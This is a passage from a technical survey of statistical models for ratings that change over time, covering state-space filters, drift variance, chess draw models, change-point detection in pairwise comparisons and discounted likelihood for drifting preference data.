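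Coulom's Whole-History Rating finds all players' most probable rating paths together by maximising the expression at the start of this section. This avoids the errors that build up when a system approximates one game at a time, though the error bars still rely on a normal approximation around those paths. Coulom reports better predictions than Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and a method that gives old games less weight. Adding a game takes less than a thousandth of a second.

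The earlier statistical work was slower but more flexible. According to *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments* (Cattelan, Varin and Firth, 2013), in 1994 Fahrmeir and Tutz considered three models of how scores change over time: a random walk, a second-order random walk (in which recent changes tend to continue), and a trend with a varying slope. They fitted these models by empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the prior from the data.

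In his 1993 thesis, Glickman drew random samples from the full distribution of the score paths. This avoids the normal approximation, but it becomes impractical with thousands of players and many periods (Glickman, 2025, *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*).

Cattelan and colleagues' own model has no hidden randomness in the scores. A team's home score is a weighted average of its past home results, and a separate average covers its away results. After each home game,

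$$\text{new score}=\lambda\,b\,r+(1-\lambda)\times\text{old score},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the data determine $\lambda$ and $b$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $b=2$, a team with a score of 1.2 moves to 1.28 after a win and 1.08 after a loss. Even a team that never loses keeps a finite score, below 2.

But a win counts the same against any opponent, which matters little in Italy's Serie A, where every team plays every other home and away. It would matter much more in a game where players choose their opponents. In the 2009–10 NBA season, the ranking by average score was close to the ranking from a static fit, with Cleveland first and New Jersey last in both.

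### When a random walk is the wrong prior

A random walk has no tendency to return to the average, so the spread between players grows without limit. Suppose scores start with variance 1 and $q=0.05$. At the start, a player whose score is higher by one standard deviation of the difference between two players has an 80% chance of winning. After 100 periods the expected variance is 6, and a lead of one standard deviation, now larger, gives a 97% chance. Few leagues become that one-sided, and many have rules to prevent it. A random walk also predicts no further change for a young player who has improved every year.

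An alternative to the random walk shrinks each score slightly towards the average before adding the random step. In their simulations, Szczecinski and Tihon multiplied each score by 0.998 per day and added a step with variance 0.004, which keeps the spread of scores constant. However, if a player has no games, the estimate of their score then moves towards the average without any evidence. Glickman therefore prefers the random walk, and in practice stops increasing a player's uncertainty once it reaches 120 Elo points.

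The size of the steps may also vary. Duffield and colleagues suggest separate drift variances for the season and the break between seasons. Glickman's *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (2001) makes the variance random, because a fixed variance does not allow for sudden changes.

Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser offer a more general solution in *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* by modelling each score path as a *Gaussian process*, which means that the scores at any set of dates have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function $k(t,t')$ sets how strongly the scores at two dates are related. Different functions describe constant scores, straight-line trends, random walks, smooth curves or a fresh start each season, and adding functions combines these patterns.

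For basketball, the best combination was a constant plus a temporary part with covariance proportional to $e^{-|t-t'|/\ell}$. The fitted timescale $\ell$ was 1.75 years, so the temporary part's correlation with its earlier value is 0.56 after one year and 0.06 after five. A team's advantage mostly fades, but the constant part lets some teams stay stronger than others. The paper also reports a timescale of 7.47 years for tennis. That timescale is hard to reconcile with its best tennis model, a straight line plus a random walk, because neither part has a characteristic timescale.

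### Fitting flexible paths quickly

Direct calculation with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations for each player. The algorithm in *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* avoids this in three steps:

1. It replaces each game by an artificial, normally distributed measurement of each player's score, chosen to have nearly the same effect as the real result.
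2. It runs a Kalman filter and smoother on each player's measurements separately. For the covariance functions above, a state of at most three numbers per player reproduces the Gaussian process exactly, before any are combined.
3. It recalculates the artificial measurements from the new score estimates and repeats the process until the values settle, usually within 100 rounds.

The time per round grows in proportion to the number of games. For a database of 7.2 million chess games, a round took just over five seconds on 16 processor threads.

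This Gaussian process is the time-varying model that beat constant scores in the comparison described earlier. The paper chose each covariance function using the first 70% of the games, then predicted the rest. Its average log losses compare with those of Elo and TrueSkill as follows:

| Data | Elo | TrueSkill | Gaussian process | Best model of the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.552 | Straight line plus random walk |
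| Basketball | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.630 | Constant plus temporary part |
| World football | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.926 | Constant plus temporary part |
| Chess, 1950–1980 | 1.035 | 1.030 | 1.026 | Constant plus random walk |

The Gaussian process had the lowest loss on every dataset, but the improvements were small. The improvement over TrueSkill also combines two effects, because TrueSkill models the paths differently and processes the games only once. In tennis, the best model still contains a random walk, so part of the improvement could come from revisiting old games. In chess, constant scores predicted the correct outcome slightly more often than the Gaussian process (47.8% against 47.4%), though their log loss was higher.

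Including information about the match, in this case home advantage, reduced the football loss from 0.926 to 0.900, about as much as replacing Elo with the Gaussian process did.

### How much the choice of filter matters

Duffield and colleagues compared several filters by training each on three years of results and testing it on the next year. Besides a Kalman filter like the one above, they used a particle filter, which represents each score by many random candidate values, and a model with a finite list of skill levels. TrueSkill2 is a later member of the TrueSkill family with drifting scores. Their test losses were:

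| Method | Women's tennis | English football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, adapted for draws | 0.636 | 0.973 | 1.001 |
| Glicko | 0.636 | – | – |
| Kalman filter | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| TrueSkill2 | 0.668 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Particle filter | 0.639 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Finite skill levels | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.976 |

They conclude that methods with an explicit model clearly outperform Elo and Glicko. The table supports this for football and chess, where draws are common and Glicko gives no draw probabilities. In tennis, Elo was within 0.001 of the best methods, and TrueSkill2 was the worst. For football, a model that also used the number of goals reached between 0.950 and 0.954, which was a bigger improvement than any change of filter produced.

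Szczecinski and Tihon found even smaller differences within single seasons. In the second half of the season, their filter and an Elo-type update had losses of 0.678 each in ice hockey, 0.974 and 0.976 in English football, and 0.640 and 0.641 in American football. They chose both methods' settings on the same games. The filter had no advantage early in the season either. Over roughly each team's first eight games, the losses were 0.688 for both methods in ice hockey, 1.055 and 1.052 in English football, and 0.679 and 0.678 in American football. But the filter's ratings settled faster. In the 2009–10 English football season, they approached their final values after about 50 days, compared with about 200 for the Elo-type ratings.

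### Estimating the drift variance

An analyst can use a filter to choose $q$ from the data. Before each game, the filter gives a probability for each possible result. Multiplying together the probabilities it gave to the actual results yields the likelihood of the whole record, and the analyst picks the $q$ that maximizes this likelihood. With one or two unknown settings, a grid search is enough.

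With more settings, Duffield and colleagues use the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It starts from a guess for $q$, runs the smoother, sets the new $q$ to the average expected squared step between periods, and repeats. The expected square must include the uncertainty about the step:

$$E\big[(\beta_{t+1}-\beta_t)^2\big]=(\mu^*_{t+1}-\mu^*_t)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\beta_{t+1}-\beta_t),$$

where the expectation and variance are conditional on all the results. In the steady-state example with $q=0.05$, the variance term averages 0.047 and the squared change in the smoothed curve only 0.003. An analyst who measured drift from the plotted curve alone would underestimate $q$ by a factor of almost 20.

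An approximate filter can also lead the algorithm to the wrong settings. On the tennis data, TrueSkill2's normal approximation distorted the likelihood so much that the search missed the best settings, which the particle filter and the finite-level model both found. Duffield and colleagues suspect that this explains TrueSkill2's poor tennis result.

### The cost of a wrong drift variance

A moderate error in $q$ does little harm to predictions but can make the uncertainty estimates badly wrong. Suppose a player's true drift variance is 0.01 and every opponent is evenly matched and has a known score. Treating the update as linear gives these long-run results:

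| Assumed $q$ | Actual typical error | Error the filter reports | Coverage of its 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22% |
| 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 95% |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 99% |

Setting $q$ four times too large or too small raises the typical error by only 12%. This adds about 0.006 to the log loss per game, which is hard to detect in one season. But when $q$ is too small, the intervals miss the true score about four times as often as they should. Overestimating $q$ is therefore safer for an analyst who needs trustworthy error bars.

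Szczecinski and Tihon's simulations also showed that $q$ had a limited effect on predictions. They averaged 5,000 runs of a 100-day season, and changing $q$ affected performance less than random variation between runs did. The rate at which scores shrink towards the average mattered more. The same simulations replaced five of the 20 players after day 40. A filter with a separate variance for each player adapted more quickly than one with a shared variance, because it could raise the newcomers' variances alone.

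Because a wrong value of $q$ does little harm to predictions, $q$ is also hard to estimate. For English football, the value that gave the best predictions was $10^{-7}$, while the starting variance was 0.04. Even 400 steps would add only 0.00004 to the variance, so the filter treats the scores as practically constant within a season. This does not show that the teams' strengths were constant, because 38 noisy games per team provide little information about slow changes.

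### Draws in correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players may take weeks over a move and usually use computers to help them. About 95% of games between top players end in a draw. The International Correspondence Chess Federation found that its Elo ratings hardly moved at that level, and asked Glickman for a replacement.

Glickman's model lets the chance of a draw depend on the players' strength. For players $i$ and $j$, the probabilities of the three results are proportional to

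$$\text{win: } e^{\beta_i},\qquad \text{loss: } e^{\beta_j},\qquad \text{draw: } \exp\!\left(c_0+(1+c_1)\,\frac{\beta_i+\beta_j}{2}\right).$$

Among games with a winner, the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. If $c_1$ is positive, pairs of stronger players draw more often. The scores follow a random walk from one three-month period to the next, and a filter updates each player's score separately at the end of each period.

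The data were 392,658 games among 8,976 players from January 2016 to March 2022. Glickman started the filter on the first 20 periods and chose the settings that best predicted the last five. The chosen random step had a standard deviation of 0.460, or 80 Elo points, per quarter. The fitted chance of a draw between two equally rated players was 42% at a rating of 1500 and 95% at 2500.

The federation did not adopt these values. Many players with old ratings above 2400 would have had new ratings above 3000, which officials thought the members would not accept. Draws between top players would also have changed their ratings too little, which was one of the main problems the new system was meant to fix. The version in use since 2023 has steps of 25 points, so its drift variance is about a tenth of the variance that predicted best. Its draw probabilities for the same two pairs are 60% and 80%.

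Glickman reports that the adopted system still predicts well. In the five test periods, it gave the winner less than an even chance, leaving out the probability of a draw, in only 14.8% of the 5,149 decisive games. This shows that the ratings are informative, but it does not measure how much accuracy the federation gave up. The calculation above suggests that the stated uncertainties could lose more accuracy than the predictions.

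### What sets the overall level

A common shift in scores leaves win probabilities unchanged, so ordinary wins and losses can't show whether all players are improving together. A state-space model's estimate of that shift comes from the prior. Duffield and colleagues, for example, set the average starting score to zero. If 10,000 players start with variance 1 and take independent steps with variance $q=0.05$, the average of their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.024 after 100 periods. The model therefore assigns almost no probability to a large change in the average, but only because it treats the players' steps as independent. Better training methods that helped everyone equally would violate this assumption without changing the win probabilities.

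Draws could in principle reveal the overall level of the scores in Glickman's model, because adding the same amount to every score changes the chance of a draw if $c_1$ is not zero. A rise in draws would then look like a rise in everyone's strength, although the cause might be better chess computers. Under the original update, two equal players who drew would both gain points when $c_1$ is positive. Glickman considered this undesirable and changed the update so that their ratings stay the same.

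In practice, players joining and leaving also shift the overall level of ratings. If both players have the same $K$, an Elo game transfers points from one to the other and leaves the total unchanged. Suppose 50 weak newcomers enter a pool of 100 players at 1500, lose 200 points each to the established players and quit. They leave 10,000 points behind, so the established players' average rises by 100 although none of them has improved, an effect called *rating inflation*. If newcomers instead improve and retire with more points than they brought, the remaining players' average falls.

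Unequal step sizes can change the total even when nobody leaves. If a newcomer with $K=40$ loses to an equally rated veteran with $K=10$, the newcomer drops 20 points and the veteran gains 5, so the total falls by 15. The same happens in filters that track a variance for each player, because the less certain score moves further.

The starting rating of newcomers therefore anchors the scale. The chess federation's data analysis used a prior with a mean of 1800 and a standard deviation of 250 for unrated players. A fixed starting value helps keep ratings comparable between years if each year's newcomers are equally strong on average. If newcomers become stronger, they take points from established players, whose ratings fall even if they play as well as before. Language model leaderboards have the same problem, since new models are usually stronger than old ones.

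## Scores that change abruptly

A filter that expects small random steps needs many games to catch up with a sudden change. If a company replaces all its labelers at once, for example, the scores may jump in a day and then hold steady. The *piecewise-constant* model makes the earlier assumption of rare jumps precise. It divides the record at unknown dates $\eta_1<\dots<\eta_K$, the change points, and gives each segment its own fixed list of scores:

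$$\beta(t)=\beta^{(k)}\quad\text{for }\eta_k\le t<\eta_{k+1},$$

where $\eta_0$ and $\eta_{K+1}$ are the start and end of the record. The analyst has to estimate the number of change points, their dates and the scores in each segment.

### What smoothing does to a jump

Suppose A and B play 400 games. A has an 80% chance of winning each of the first 200 and a 20% chance of winning each of the rest, so the score difference drops from 1.39 to −1.39. An average over 50 games on either side estimates A's chance as about 50% at the jump and about 35% at 25 games after it, although the true chance is always either 80% or 20%.

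A window of 10 games on either side limits the blur to about 20 games, but it raises the standard error elsewhere from 0.04 to 0.09. An analyst who knew the date of the jump could average all 200 games on each side and get a standard error of 0.03 with no blur.

### Searching over segmentations

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, estimate the dates from the comparisons themselves. Let $L(I)$ be minus the log-likelihood of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the comparisons in segment $I$. Their method picks the segmentation $\mathcal P$ that minimises

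$$\sum_{I\in\mathcal P}L(I)+\gamma\,|\mathcal P|,$$

where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of segments and $\gamma$ is a penalty for each one. If A wins exactly 80% and then 20% of the games in the example, a single segment has a loss of 277, and splitting it at the jump reduces the loss to 200. The method therefore prefers the split to no split as long as $\gamma$ is below 77.

There are more than $10^{120}$ ways to divide 400 games into segments. *Dynamic programming* avoids checking them all. Let $F(r)$ be the lowest penalised loss for the first $r$ comparisons, with $F(0)=0$. If the last segment starts just after comparison $l$, everything before it must already have the best segmentation, so

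$$F(r)=\min_{0\le l<r}\big\{F(l)+L\big((l,r]\big)+\gamma\big\}.$$

The algorithm computes $F(1),F(2),\dots$ in turn, records the best $l$ each time, and traces these records back from the end to find the change points. For 400 games this takes 80,200 fits. The running time grows as $T^2$ times the time for one fit to all $T$ comparisons.

A second step, *local refinement*, re-estimates each change point separately. It searches a stretch that starts one-third of the way from the previous estimate to this one and ends two-thirds of the way from this one to the next. With first estimates at comparisons 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, the search for the middle one runs from 1,333 to 2,667. It tries every way to split the stretch in two and keeps the split with the highest likelihood. If every first estimate is off by at most a fifth of the shortest segment's length, each stretch contains exactly one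 true change point.

### When the method finds the right dates

The theory assumes one comparison at each time step, between a pair drawn at random from a fixed comparison graph with $|E|$ edges. Let $N$ be the number of items, $\Delta$ the length of the shortest segment, and $\kappa$ the size of the smallest jump, measured as the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists of scores. No item ever has less than a chance $p$ of winning. The graph enters through

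$$G=\frac{|E|\,N\,d_{\max}}{\lambda_2^2},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of opponents any item has, and $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the graph is. ($\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and it is zero if the graph is disconnected.) For 20 items, $G$ is about 180 if every pair can meet and about 83,000 if each item meets only its two neighbours in a ring.

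The main condition is that $\Delta\kappa^2$ is much larger than $K p^{-4}\,G\log(TN)$. Long segments can therefore make up for small jumps. Under this condition, Li and colleagues prove that with high probability the method finds the right number of change points, and that after refinement each one is within

$$\frac{C\,G\log(TN)}{p^{2}\kappa^{2}}$$

comparisons of the truth, for some unspecified constant $C$. Halving the jump quadruples this bound. Longer segments hardly affect it, so the error becomes a negligible fraction of each segment as data accumulate. Before refinement the bound also contains a factor of $K$, and $p^{-4}$ instead of $p^{-2}$. With a minimum win probability of 10%, that makes it $100K$ times larger, apart from constants.

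For a single change point and a complete graph, the condition matches, up to logarithmic factors, the known requirement for the easier task of testing whether two samples of comparisons have the same scores. But it is a poor guide to practical sample sizes. In the smallest simulation below, $\Delta\kappa^2$ is more than 1,000 times too small to meet the condition, even if all unspecified constants equal 1, yet the method found the right number of change points in every run.

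### Simulations and basketball

In these simulations the scores were evenly spaced, the best item beat the worst 90% of the time, and each change reversed the order of the items or rearranged it in large blocks. Since no rival method existed, Li and colleagues built some. One draws 50 random intervals, finds the best single split in each by likelihood, keeps the strongest if it passes a threshold, and repeats the search on both sides. Another does the same with each item's wins minus losses instead of a fitted model. The table gives the average location error in comparisons, with the number of runs out of 100 that found the right number of change points in brackets:

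| Items | Change points | Comparisons per segment | Dynamic programming | Random intervals, likelihood | Random intervals, win counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 500 | 9.2 (100) | 15.2 (100) | 15.4 (100) |
| 20 | 3 | 800 | 9.0 (100) | 240.5 (40) | 5.8 (100) |
| 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 13.4 (100) | 111.9 (79) | 22.9 (99) |
| 100 | 3 | 2,000 | 12.4 (100) | 412.3 (57) | 17.9 (100) |

The win-count method was nearly as accurate as dynamic programming and took less than a second, while dynamic programming took between 50 and 402 seconds. According to the paper, the win-count method can miss a change that leaves every item's average win rate the same, but the win probabilities in its three-item example do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they did, and all pairs met equally often, the average win rates would determine the scores, so any change in scores would also change the win rates.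 The more practical weakness is that win counts, like other rankings by win rate, ignore opponents' strength.

Smaller changes were much harder to find. When each change reshuffled the scores of only 10 of the 20 items, dynamic programming found the right number of change points in 67 of 100 runs, and its average location error was 363 comparisons, almost half a segment. When each change reshuffled all 20 scores, it found the right number in every run, with an average location error of 24 comparisons.

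The real data were professional basketball results for 24 teams from 1980–81 to 2015–16. Dynamic programming found seven change points, and the likelihood method with random intervals found four. The clearest change came in 1998, when Michael Jordan retired. The Chicago Bulls fell from first place, with a 72% chance of beating an average team, to last, with 24%.

Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, found nine change points in the same data, but only five of the dates match. Both papers support their dates with events from basketball history, but in 36 seasons an analyst could find a supporting event for almost any date. Han and Lee also report a loss of about 8,000, compared with 8,880 for the earlier method. Two extra change points are unlikely to explain this 10% reduction, which is about as large as the whole benefit of letting basketball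 scores vary over time in the study by Maystre and colleagues. Han and Lee's covariates (salary, three-point shooting and rebounds) cannot explain it either. Each has one fixed value per team, so the model can produce only scores that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could also produce.

### Choosing the penalty

If the penalty is too small, the method splits the data at chance fluctuations. Even when nothing has changed, an extra split at a date chosen in advance raises the log-likelihood by about $(N-1)/2$ on average, or 11.5 for 24 teams. Searching for the best date raises it further. The short segments have noisy scores, and some may contain an undefeated team. If the penalty is too large, the method merges segments whose true scores differ. In the example with A and B, a penalty of 80 would leave a single segment with a score difference of zero.

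The penalty in the theorem depends on the unknown number of change points and an unspecified constant, so Li and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validation. For each candidate, they find change points from the odd-numbered comparisons and fit scores to the even-numbered ones within each segment. They then choose the candidate with the lowest loss on the even-numbered comparisons. As described, this procedure favours too many change points, because extra segments nearly always improve the fit to the data used to estimate their scores. Using the scores fitted to the odd-numbered comparisons instead would avoid the problem.

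Pein and Shah (2021) show in *Cross-validation for change-point regression* that cross-validation with squared error can also fail near a jump, selecting too few or too many change points even when the changes are obvious. Suppose a noiseless series of about 1,000 measurements starts at 1, drops to 0 for the last 15 values of the first half, and is 10 for the second half. If the data are split into odd and even positions, one observation in each fold can fall on the wrong side of the large jump. With the correct two change points, these two observations add 200 to the total error. With only the large change point, the total is about 196, so cross-validation misses the smaller change. This problem is more limited with wins and losses, because one result adds at most 2.3 to the log loss if no predicted probability is below 10%.

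Han and Lee avoid tuning by using the *minimum description length* principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest encoding of the data. Without covariates, a segment of $m$ comparisons adds a penalty of about $\frac{N-1}{2}\log m+\log T$. They speed up the search with an algorithm called PELT, which discards split dates that can no longer be optimal.

In the paper's simulations without covariates, this method found the right number of change points in 96% to 100% of runs, compared with 69% to 93% for the method of Li and colleagues. The simulated scores reportedly lay between −0.3 and 0.3. With ten items and 400 comparisons per segment, a typical change between such scores would raise the log-likelihood by roughly 10, including gains from chance, but the criterion requires an increase of more than 20. The simulated jumps were therefore probably larger than reported, which makes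 the comparison hard to interpret.

### Slow drift that looks like jumps

A piecewise-constant fit represents a slow trend as a series of jumps. In the earlier example of 1,000 games, the chance of winning rises steadily from 50% to 80%. Splitting the record in half improves the log-likelihood by about 12, and a third segment adds about 2 more. With a penalty of 5, the method would therefore usually report one jump, from about 57% to 73%, although there was none. With 10,000 games and the same penalty, it would report about three jumps. The number of false change points grows roughly as the cube root of the number of games.

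In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) found that standard methods reported far too many changes of rock layer in about 4,000 measurements from a borehole, because the signal also fluctuated within layers. Raising the penalty reduced the number of reported changes, but there were still too many.

Their solution combines a random walk with occasional jumps. For a single score difference $d$, the same idea would charge each step

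$$\min\left\{\frac{(d_{t+1}-d_t)^2}{2q},\ \gamma\right\},$$

where $q$ is the variance of the random steps. Small steps cost the same as in a state-space model, but no step costs more than $\gamma$. With $q=0.001$ and $\gamma=5$, any step larger than 0.1 counts as a jump. Romano and colleagues also model correlation between successive errors, which can look like a change in level. Their method is for numerical measurements with normal noise, so wins and losses would need a new algorithm.

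*Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* combines drift and jumps by letting each group's scores vary smoothly while only the groups' membership changes abruptly. Dynamic programming chooses the dates of the changes from a preset list, which for basketball contained season breaks and trade deadlines, so the method cannot place a change on any other date, such as that of an injury in December. In simulations it found the right number of changes in 80% to 100% of runs, whereas grouping the items separately between each pair of candidate dates and comparing the results found too many in at least 96%.

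Several kinds of evidence can help an analyst decide between a jump and a drift:

- **Held-out games near the proposed date.** In the example with A and B, a smooth curve that predicts 50% at the jump has an expected log loss of 0.69 per game, compared with 0.50 for the correct probabilities.
- **Trends within segments.** A real jump leaves none. Several jumps in the same direction, with a trend inside each segment, suggest drift.
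- **Stability.** A large, real jump should stay at nearly the same date when the analyst lowers the penalty or adds data. False jumps tend to move and multiply.
- **An independent cause.** A trade or a change of labelers is better evidence if the analyst names its date before looking at the estimates.

A small dataset may not be enough to distinguish a jump from a steady rise. In the example of the steady rise, the true straight line fits better than the best single jump by only about 4 units of log-likelihood over 1,000 games. With 100 games and the same total rise, the difference would be about 0.4.

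### Detecting a change as it happens

All of these methods need a complete record. Someone who needs current scores has to detect a jump soon after it happens, with few later comparisons to confirm it, and detecting it sooner raises the risk of a false alarm. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes the aim of online detection as minimising the delay between a change and its detection.

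CUSUM, a standard online method, keeps a running tally of the evidence for a change. To detect a fall in A's chance of beating B from 80% to 20%, it adds 1 for each win by B and subtracts 1 for each win by A, but never lets the tally go below zero. With an alarm threshold of 4, it detects the change after about 6 games on average, starting from a tally of zero, and gives a false alarm about every 560 games. Raising the threshold to 6 increases the delay to about 9 games and the time between false alarms to about 9,100. For a fall from 55% to 45%, keeping false alarms about 560 games apart requires a threshold of 13, which increases the delay to about 88 games.

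According to Li and colleagues, Höhle tested CUSUM on Bradley–Terry data in 2010 but proved no guarantees. They leave online detection to future work. More of the theory comes from *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the result of that choice. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) proposes an algorithm for pairwise comparisons that alternates between two phases. In the first, it runs a learner designed for fixed win probabilities. In the second, it monitors recent results for several pairs, each in its own window, and restarts the learner if it detects a change. The paper notes that smaller changes are harder to detect.

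*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) generalizes this approach by combining a learner designed for fixed conditions, a change detector that restarts the learner, and a schedule of forced exploration. Without forced exploration, a learner that had stopped choosing an option might never discover that the option had improved. The method does not require knowing in advance how often conditions change.

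*PREFER* (2026) tests two versions of software that summarises product reviews and learns from feedback which aspects a user cares about. When a simulated user's interest moved gradually between aspects, both versions followed with a lag. The version that chose some of its evidence at random recovered better, probably because it did not get stuck on its early choices.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tests sudden changes in preference. In 1,000 tutoring dialogues, the student's preference switched between direct and interactive teaching at a random turn from the second to the seventh. After the switch, the assistant selected the newly preferred style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of dialogues and never selected it in 33.8%. Its training had included only students with fixed preferences.

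## Drifting reward functions: discounted likelihood and the total amount of change

A change-point method counts a hundred tiny shifts as a hundred changes. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021) warn in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* that a learner tuned to the number of changes will discard old data too quickly when preferences drift smoothly. For the linear reward $\phi(x,a)^\top\theta_t$, the variation budget $B_T$ instead limits the total distance that $\theta_t$ moves, so a hundred steps of length 0.01 use as much of the budget as one jump of length 1. The budget alone is not enough to model the drift, but an estimator can still give recent comparisons more weight than old ones.

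### Discounts, windows and restarts

Son and colleagues do this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Suppose comparison $i$ took place at step $t_i$, between responses $a_i$ and $a_i'$ to the prompt $x_i$. Let $z_i=\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,a_i')$ be the difference between their features, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the person preferred $a_i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the current weights $\theta_T$ minimises the discounted negative log-likelihood

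$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\Big[o_i\log\sigma(z_i^\top\theta)+(1-o_i)\log\sigma(-z_i^\top\theta)\Big].$$

The latest comparisons, from step $T-1$, get weight 1, and comparisons $k$ steps older get weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=1$, the method reduces to the ordinary static fit. With $\gamma<1$, the weights over a long record add up to about $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective number of steps. The same weights can multiply the terms of the DPO loss.

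A *sliding window* gives full weight to the last $w$ steps and none to earlier ones. Under steady drift, it performs nearly the same as discounting. A discounted average with $\gamma=0.9$ has the same variance as a plain average over a 19-step window, and in both the average observation is 9 steps old. The two therefore have the same learning error and, if the weights move at a constant rate, the same tracking error.

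After a sudden jump they behave differently. This is the share of the total weight that still goes to comparisons from before the jump:

| Steps of data since the jump | Discount, $\gamma=0.9$ | Window of 19 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 74% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% |
| 19 | 14% | 0% |
| 30 | 4% | 0% |

The discount reacts faster at first, but the window eventually forgets the old preferences completely.

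A *restart* strategy discards all past comparisons at regular intervals and begins again. Its memory grows from nothing to the full interval, so its estimates are poor just after each restart, even if preferences have not changed.

Discounting also saves memory when the outcomes are numbers and the fit uses least squares, because the learner can multiply its running totals by $\gamma$ at each step, add the new observation and discard the old data. The logistic likelihood does not allow this, so an exact fit to wins and losses still needs the old comparisons.

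### Learning and tracking in the gradient

Besides a known budget and a minimum number of comparisons at every step before $T$, Son and colleagues assume a maximum number per step, bounded features and weights, and responses that vary in every direction of the feature space.

At the minimum of the loss, its gradient is zero. To see how far the true weights $\theta_T$ are from that minimum, evaluate the gradient there. With its sign reversed, it is the sum of two parts:

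$$\underbrace{\sum_i\gamma^{T-1-t_i}\big(o_i-\sigma(z_i^\top\theta_{t_i})\big)z_i}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_i\gamma^{T-1-t_i}\big(\sigma(z_i^\top\theta_{t_i})-\sigma(z_i^\top\theta_T)\big)z_i}_{\text{tracking}}.$$

The learning part compares each answer with its probability at the time. These differences average to zero, so they tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate. The tracking part compares the probability at the time with today's probability. If people chose a response 73% of the time last year and would choose it 50% of the time now, each of last year's comparisons contributes a gap of 0.23, and asking more people last year would not have reduced that gap. Faury and colleagues introduced this split for drifting generalized linear models by considering the estimate that noiseless answers would give.

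The analysis then divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss to get an error in the weights. Each comparison's curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a win probability, so the bound contains $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest possible value of $p(1-p)$. If all win probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, $c$ is 0.09. In Son and colleagues' illustrative simulation, however, reward differences reach 60, which makes $c$ about $10^{-26}$. The bound is then far too large to be useful for estimating the actual error, although it can still show how the error scales.

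If the estimate falls outside the allowed range despite a small penalty on large weights, the analysis replaces it with the closest allowed weights, measuring distance by the effect on the gradient.

### The regret bound and a worked example

The theorem concerns *regret*, the shortfall in expected reward at time $T$ compared with a policy trained on the true current weights. (A policy is a rule that gives each response a probability.) For $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, Son and colleagues set

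$$\gamma=1-\left(\frac{B_T}{dT}\right)^{1/2}$$

and state that the regret is then at most of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Because the number of comparisons per step is bounded, these must come from a longer record with the same total drift, not from more labelers per day.

Their simulation with eight rotating weights, described earlier, has 100 steps with 20 comparisons each, and the weights move only during the middle third. The path has length $\pi$, so

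$$1-\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{3.14}{8\times100}}\approx0.063,$$

which gives $\gamma\approx0.94$ and about 16 effective steps. The last 35 steps, in which the weights already have their final values, get 90% of the total weight instead of 35%. The exact value of $\gamma$ matters little here, since test accuracy stayed above 80% for every value tried between 0.5 and 0.97.

The short form of the bound cannot be right when $B_T$ is very small. As $B_T$ goes to zero it also goes to zero, which would mean perfect learning from a finite number of noisy answers. The full bound does not have this problem. Ignoring constants, it is

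$$\sqrt{\frac{T(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T-1}}}\;\sqrt{\frac dn}\;\left(1+\frac{B_T}{T(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\right).$$

In the last bracket, the 1 represents learning and the fraction represents tracking. As $B_T$ goes to zero, $\gamma$ goes to 1 and the bound approaches $\sqrt{d/n}$, the usual rate for constant preferences.

When $B_T$ is larger than about $d/T$, the recommended $\gamma$ gives a learning term of order $(dB_T/n)^{1/4}$ and a tracking term of order $d(B_T/n)^{1/2}$. The short form takes its powers of $d$ and $B_T$ from the tracking term and its power of $n$ from the learning term. This simplification is valid unless $B_T$ is below about $1/d^3$, but it can be very loose. If preferences drift at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the short form grows with the length of the record while the full bound stays constant. A longer history does not help in that case, because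 only the recent part is relevant.

### A jump just before the present

A more serious problem is that the theorem allows the weights to make their entire budgeted change at the last step. Suppose the weights equal $\theta$ up to step $T-1$, and at step $T$ they either stay there or reverse to $-\theta$. The dataset ends at step $T-1$, so it is the same in both cases, and any given method produces the same policy in both. The rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, so anything the policy gains in one case it loses in the other. Its average regret over the two cases is therefore a fixed positive number, however long the record. The theorem cannot hold for every path within the budget, because it implies that the regret shrinks to zero.

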